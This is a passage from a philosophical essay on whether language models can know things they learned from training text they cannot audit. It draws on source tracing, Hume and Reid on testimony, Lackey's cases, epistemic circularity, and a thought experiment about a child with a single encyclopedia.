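If a predictor is never right, its answer must be wrong, yet both models became much more likely to choose that answer. They did use simpler negative advice, becoming less likely to choose an option when told that a professor thought it was wrong. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, so much larger models may make better use of a predictor's stated accuracy.

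### Tracing an answer to its training texts

Searching the web gives a model new documents but does not reveal which training documents produced its answer. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to find out. Developers can put markers in the data before training and look for them in the output, as source-aware training does with document identifiers. This identifies sources explicitly but requires changes to the data or the training. Researchers can also take a finished model and estimate which training texts most affect the probability of its answer. This needs no preparation, but the result is only probable.

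If the developers have released the training data, a simpler method is to search it for text that matches the answer. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open Olmo models, finds passages in their training data that match parts of an answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the answer from that passage, but doesn't prove that it did.

A model's answer about a common fact may not depend on any single source. If 900 of 1,000 recipes give 350°F and the model matches their frequencies, removing one of the 900 from the training data lowers the probability of 350°F from 0.9 to 0.8999. But if only one page gives a councillor's birthday, removing it would leave the model to guess among 365 dates. Tracing answers to their sources is therefore most informative for obscure facts, where models are also least reliable.

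Tracing claims to their sources can also expose copying, for example by showing that a thousand documents with the same dose all cite one manual. But it does not show whether the manual is right. In the case of the misprinted cookbook, tracing would lead back to the book but would not reveal the printer's error.

### Which kinds of "cannot audit" remain

The table shows how each check addresses the four things a model may lack: a record of its training data, information about where the texts came from, independent evidence and independent standards of judgement.

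| Check | No record | Unknown origins | No independent evidence | No independent standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Remains | Remains | Solved for mathematics | Solved for mathematics |
| Running code and grading results | Remains | Remains | Solved if the expected results come from calculation or measurement | Solved for whatever the tests cover |
| Ratings by people | Remains | Remains | Solved if the raters have evidence of their own | The raters' standards take over |
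| Reading documents | Remains | Solved for the new documents only | Solved if the new documents do not repeat the old sources | Remains |
| Tracing | Solved if the corpus is open | Mostly solved if the corpus is open | Remains | Remains |

A model could combine several of these checks to correct the manual's doses. Tracing might show that all the model's evidence came from the manual, and a search might find a new clinical trial with a lower dose. The model would then have to choose between the trial and the manual, using standards it had learned from a corpus in which the manual was a respected source. A formal proof requires no such choice, because the kernel accepts or rejects each step.

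## Whether trusting sources one cannot check rules out knowledge

Proof checkers, instruments and web searches can test only part of what a language model has learned. For much of the rest, such as a councillor's birthday or the date of a battle, the model has to rely on its corpus. A sceptic can argue that this rules out knowledge:

1. The model's belief rests on its corpus.
2. The model cannot rule out that the corpus is wrong on this point.
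3. To know something, one must be able to rule out being wrong about it.
4. Therefore, the model does not know it.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. The first two are debatable for a cake's baking temperature, since a wrong temperature would conflict with much else that people have written, and a model with the right tool could look for other evidence. They are hard to deny for a birthday that appears on a single page. If we grant the first two steps for such facts, the argument depends on the third.

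### What the third step does to people

The third step implies that a woman who believes she was born on 3 May does not know her own birthday. She doesn't remember being born, so she relies on her parents, who told her the date, and on her birth certificate, which records the date her father reported to a clerk. If he was wrong by a day, she has been wrong all her life, and she cannot rule this out. The hospital's records would only give her another report.

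If trusting sources one cannot check ruled out knowledge, no one would know that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, because the witnesses are dead and historians depend on what chroniclers wrote. Scientists also rely on other people's measurements. An astronomer who has measured the distances to many stars will still take the boiling point of mercury from a table. Gelfert (2018) reports in *Testimony* that most philosophers think testimony, or what other people say or write, may be the only way to know as much as we think we do.

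The third step even casts doubt on whether people know what they see for themselves, since a birdwatcher looking at a goldfinch cannot rule out that it is a perfect mechanical copy. A sceptic can accept that nobody knows much of anything, but that conclusion is not specific to language models.

One way to repair the step is to weaken it. According to relevant alternatives theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Fred Dretske and others in the 1970s, a person knows something if she can rule out the *relevant* ways of being wrong. The birdwatcher must be able to tell a goldfinch from a greenfinch, but she can ignore mechanical copies unless somebody nearby has put them out.

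With this change, the second step no longer holds for everything a model has learned. A model may not need to rule out the possibility that thousands of cooks all misread their ovens, because that is far-fetched. But a wrong conversion in the only manual that covers a rare drug is an ordinary mistake. The sceptic would have to argue about each subject separately, and would need a principle for deciding which errors are relevant.

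The sceptic could instead replace the third step with the claim that knowing something from a source requires good reasons to trust that source. Philosophers have argued about this claim since the eighteenth century.

### Hume's demand and Reid's default trust

David Hume thought that experience has to justify our trust in what other people tell us. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that we rely on testimony only because we have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". He added that we have grounds for suspicion when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they assert, or speak with too much hesitation or too much force.

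A language model could look for most of these signs in text. But on Hume's view, they are signs of falsehood only because people have compared such reports with the facts. A learner that has only reports has never made that comparison. Its corpus may include the statement that interested witnesses often lie, but that statement is itself a report the learner has not checked against the facts.

The modern version of Hume's view is called reductionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines it as requiring a hearer to have positive reasons to think that testimony is reliable, and these reasons must not rest on testimony. Global reductionists want evidence that people in general tell the truth. Critics object that to check Alice's word we may need Bill's, and to check Bill's we may need Carly's, so the chain either returns to Alice or never ends.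 Local reductionists want evidence only about this speaker on this occasion, which is easier to get. For example, if a friend says that he has a new puppy, you can go and see it.

A model confined to text cannot observe anything for itself, so on either version it is not justified in believing any of its corpus. A model with tools can check some claims. It could study the documentation for 1,000 functions in a programming language, run them all, and find that 990 behave as described. Hume would recognise this as a record of conformity between reports and facts, and it supports trusting the documentation for the next function. It gives little reason to trust claims about recipes or birthdays because, as the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker has argued, testimony about different subjects is not equally reliable.

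People rarely meet Hume's demand either. DuVall (2026) notes in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that our general reasons for trusting others almost always come from other people alone. Three-year-olds have almost no independent reasons, yet they seem to learn a great deal from their parents, so Fricker exempts young children but not adults. If a model were likewise exempt only during pretraining, the finished assistant would need independent reasons, which pretraining doesn't supply because it provides only more testimony. Children get theirs by living among the things that people tell them about. Hume may have been less strict than his followers. O'Brien (2020) argues in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* that Hume's remarks on history in an earlier book point toward the opposite view.

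Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, held the opposite view. He thought people have an innate disposition "to confide in the veracity of others" (quoted in *T. Reid's argument*, a teaching page). He argued that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it should grow as they grow. But he thought that trust is unlimited in children and that people learn to resist it later, as *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* explains. Reid's modern followers hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her as long as she has no unanswered reason to doubt it. Some add that she must watch for such reasons.

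Reid's view supports language models less than it may seem to, even though the pretraining loss treats every next token as correct. He defends default trust partly on the grounds that people usually try to tell the truth and have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. But many writers in a corpus were producing novels, jokes or advertisements. Models have also failed to discount untrustworthy sources, absorbing plausible claims even from synthetic documents that carried a warning. Even a follower of Reid should deny that those beliefs were justified, because every document came with a reason to doubt it.

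Someone might object that nearly all of a language model's training text was addressed to other people. This matters on one theory of testimony, which holds that a hearer's belief is justified partly because the speaker has personally assured her that it is true. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey answers this theory with the example of an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. If Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than hers. The same reasoning applies to a language model that learns from text addressed to others.

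Lackey also rejects both Hume's demand and Reid's default. She and others object to Hume's demand with the case of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. The traveller seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. To challenge Reid's default, Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook that appears to be in English and describes hungry tigers eating some of their friends. The finder has no reason to believe or doubt this, and for all she can tell, the notebook is a novel. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the story, but Perrine argues in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* that her counterexample fails.

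An untrained network is in much the same position as the finder, except that it gets millions of notebooks, and their number can help. On Lackey's own theory, a hearer needs enough reasons from outside testimony to make trusting the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. We can observe that ten recipes give 350°F without believing any of them, and if the writers did not copy one another, the best explanation may be that 350°F works. A trained model could reason in the same way, which would give it modest reasons of its own, and the cooks would be reliable because they tested the recipes. This reasoning would not help with a birthday that appears only once. It also assumes that the texts are about something real, since a library of alien novels could be consistent too.

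Another of Lackey's cases bears on trust that is built into training. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn's belief is true and comes from someone who knows, but he would have held it even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Quinn does not know that Kevin is moving. The main problem is that Quinn would have ignored whatever he found if he had checked, not that he failed to check. A network that absorbed every claim in its training data would be like Quinn. Actual models are less extreme, since it is harder to teach them claims that conflict with the rest of what they have learned.

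### Asking the same source again

Someone who doubts a model's answer and has no other source can ask the model again. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a man who is unsure when his train leaves and checks his memory by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein objects that the picture cannot confirm the first memory if nothing can test the picture itself. He compares such a check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its contents are true.

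The comparison only partly fits a language model, because the model's answers can vary each time it is asked. If a newspaper printed a different invented story in each copy, buying several copies would be a sensible test. Asking a model the same question several times can likewise expose a guess, but it doesn't help detect an error the model has firmly learned. For example, if the model gives 450°F a probability of 0.9, a majority of five independent answers will be 450°F about 99 percent of the time.

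A case in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013) can be used to calculate how much one can learn from repetition. Raymond is on an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a man, "Are you a knight?" The man says yes, and Raymond believes him. Barnett calls this self-verification and holds that it does not justify Raymond's belief. Suppose the three kinds of islander are equally common and Raymond treats each answer as evidence.

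| Answers so far | Knight | Knave | Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One yes | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Ten in a row, all yes | 50% | 50% | Less than 0.1% |

Suppose knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and fools answer at random. If we ask a stranger ten times whether he is a knight and he always says yes, he is very unlikely to be a fool, but he could still be a knave, since knights and knaves would both say yes every time. For a language model, a scattered error is like a fool's answer and a consistent error is like a knave's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* draws a similar contrast for eyesight. If our vision were randomly unreliable, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would notice, but if it were systematically unreliable, we might go on trusting it.

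Checking a model's answers against its own memory can also make it look reliable when it is not, even if nobody asks it whether it is reliable. In a case by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no evidence that it does and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. Each day she looks at the gauge, believes it, and notes that the reading was correct. After ten days, she concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. It seems worthless, since she would have given a broken gauge the same perfect record. The same would happen if a model answered 100 questions about drug doses and then marked its answers from memory. It would mark nearly all of them correct, including the 40 doses it had learned wrongly from a faulty manual.

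Vogel concludes that reliabilism is false, because every step of Roxanne's reasoning uses a reliable process, yet she learns nothing about the gauge. Cohen replies that the same problem arises for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before one has reason to think the source reliable, including theories that explain justification by evidence instead of reliability.

If we had to know that a source was reliable before we could learn anything from it, nobody would know anything. To know that it was reliable, we would first have to know that some of its reports were true, either from the source itself or from another source that needed the same support. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, this reasoning would eventually become circular. The problem is ancient, and it affects people as much as language models. Crispin Wright, developing an idea of Wittgenstein's, answers that we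 are entitled to trust some sources without checking them because we could not investigate anything otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to show that the trust is practical, not that it leads to the truth.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, was more willing to accept circular arguments. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend can check by looking or by examining a photograph, but either way he uses his eyes. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. He thought sense perception is probably basic. We might find that 97 percent of a large sample of perceptual beliefs are true, but only by using perception again.

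Alston argued that this reasoning can still justify us in thinking that perception is reliable, if we are justified in believing what we see without first having to show that our eyes are reliable. But it cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts perception. He later conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same kind of argument, so such arguments do not help us decide which sources to trust. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that his view has even more serious drawbacks than he recognised.

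Alston's definition of a basic source applies differently to people and models. Newspaper readers can sometimes go and look at what a newspaper describes, so it is not a basic source for them. Text is a basic source for a network in pretraining, because all the network's evidence about whether texts are true comes from other texts. A tool that runs code or reads a thermometer ends this dependence, but only for subjects the tool can test.

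### A child with one encyclopedia

So far, the argument that models can know things has relied on the fact that people also depend on testimony. But people perceive things, act on them, run into surprises, choose their sources and remember who told them what. To see which of these abilities matter, imagine a girl who somehow understands English but whose only information about the world is one encyclopedia. Its editors checked their facts, and nearly every entry is right. But it wrongly gives 450°F for baking a cake, dates the Battle of Hastings to 1166, and lists a councillor's birthday as 8 May instead of 3 May.

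The girl gains the abilities in the table one at a time and keeps the earlier ones. The other columns show whether she could discover each error.

| Ability added | Cake | Battle | Birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and repeating | No | No | No |
| Noticing conflicts between entries | If other entries describe how ovens brown and burn food | Yes, from the entry on William the Conqueror | No |
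| Remembering who wrote each entry | As before | As before | She may come to doubt it |
| Seeing the world | If she watches someone bake | As before | No |
| Acting on the world | Yes, by baking | As before | No |
| Choosing other sources | Yes | Yes | If the new source did not copy the old one |

William the Conqueror died in 1087, so the girl will be surprised to read that he won the battle in 1166. An unlikely token in pretraining is also a surprise in a sense, because it raises the loss, but the loss rises whether the text is true or false. The girl can stop, compare the two entries and work out that one of them must be wrong.

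She can learn more from each mistake because she remembers her sources. If the same contributor wrote the entries on the battle and the councillor, the error in the first gives her a reason to doubt the second. If a model with ordinary training finds out that a drug manual is unreliable, it has no comparable way to tell which of its beliefs came from the manual. Still, knowledge doesn't seem to require this kind of memory. Sally can still know that broccoli is healthy even though she forgot where she read about it.

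If the girl has a window, she can see a goldfinch and compare it with the encyclopedia's description. This is her first evidence for trusting the encyclopedia that Hume would accept, because she has checked a report against a fact. With an oven, she can also test claims about cooking when she chooses, instead of waiting for something to appear outside. A second encyclopedia would help her check claims about the past, which she can neither see nor act on, but it adds no independent evidence if its editors copied the first.

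The encyclopedia correctly says that the Great Fire of London was in 1666, and the views differ on when, if ever, she knows this. An externalist can say that she knows it from the start, because the editors checked the date and would have printed a different one if the fire had happened in another year. On Hila's standard, a person who lacks reasons of her own must evaluate her sources consistently, so she could know the date at the earliest when she compares entries and keeps track of who wrote them. A strict follower of Hume would say that she doesn't know it before she has the window and can check the entries about birds, and might even then doubt that accuracy about birds is evidence of accuracy about fires. The sceptic's third step implies that she will never know it, even with an oven and a whole library.

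She most plausibly begins to know things when she starts to notice conflicts and change her mind because of them. Before that, she is too much like Quinn, who would have believed anything. After that, observing birds and cakes makes her better at finding errors, but it gives her no more access to the events of 1666. If she did not know the date before she had a window, it is hard to explain how watching goldfinches gave her that knowledge.

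The best explanation is that the window shows her that the encyclopedia describes a real world, which the finder of the alien notebook could not tell about the notebook. Anyone who finds this decisive will deny that a network trained only on text knows anything about the world, however well it handles conflicts. But the objection is weaker against a model that can run programs, search for new documents or take measurements, because such a model has some of the girl's later abilities.

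### Possible errors and reasons to suspect them

The possibility that the encyclopedia is wrong about the Great Fire is not evidence that it is wrong. A specific reason for doubt, however, can defeat a belief's justification. In one of Lackey's examples, an eye doctor tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and believes that it is there. She is right, and the drops have not in fact affected her vision, but like Goldman's Jones, with his supposed amnesia, she has ignored evidence against her belief. So she does not seem to know that the badger is there.

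Persia then tells her friend Fred about the badger. Fred has never heard of the eye drops and has good reason to trust her, so Lackey thinks he *does* know. In the same way, a patient might learn the right dose from a model whose confidence was unjustified. This shouldn't reassure the patient much, because the model would have sounded just as confident if the dose had been wrong.

How much a warning should change our confidence in a source's claims depends on how specific the warning is. Suppose a drug manual lists 100 doses, and a pharmacist thinks each has a 99 percent chance of being right. The publisher then announces that 40 of them are wrong, without saying which. Her confidence in any one dose should fall to 60 percent, and she cannot restore it by rereading the manual or asking a model that learned its doses from the manual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that once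 we have reason to doubt a source, we cannot remove that doubt with the source's own reports. But if the publisher releases a complete list of the 40 wrong doses, she can again trust the doses that aren't on it.

A vague warning gives a model much less reason to doubt any particular belief. If a model has a million beliefs and learns that one is false, but not which one, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the false one. If it learns that the false belief is one of its 50 beliefs about baking, the chance rises to one in 50 for each of those. That may justify checking another source before giving someone a baking temperature, but not abandoning all 50 beliefs.

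The statement that a model cannot audit its corpus is even vaguer, because it does not imply that the corpus contains any errors. Most people have never investigated their birth records, and this alone does not prevent them from knowing when they were born. But a woman who learned that the clerk in her town had often confused 3s and 8s would have a specific reason to doubt a 3 or an 8 in her recorded birth date. The sceptic's third step is much more plausible if it requires us to answer specific reasons for doubt like this one, and not every possibility of error. A model could then know the date of the Great Fire without auditing its corpus. But it would not know a drug dose if it had learned that the manual was faulty and had found nothing to show that this dose was right.
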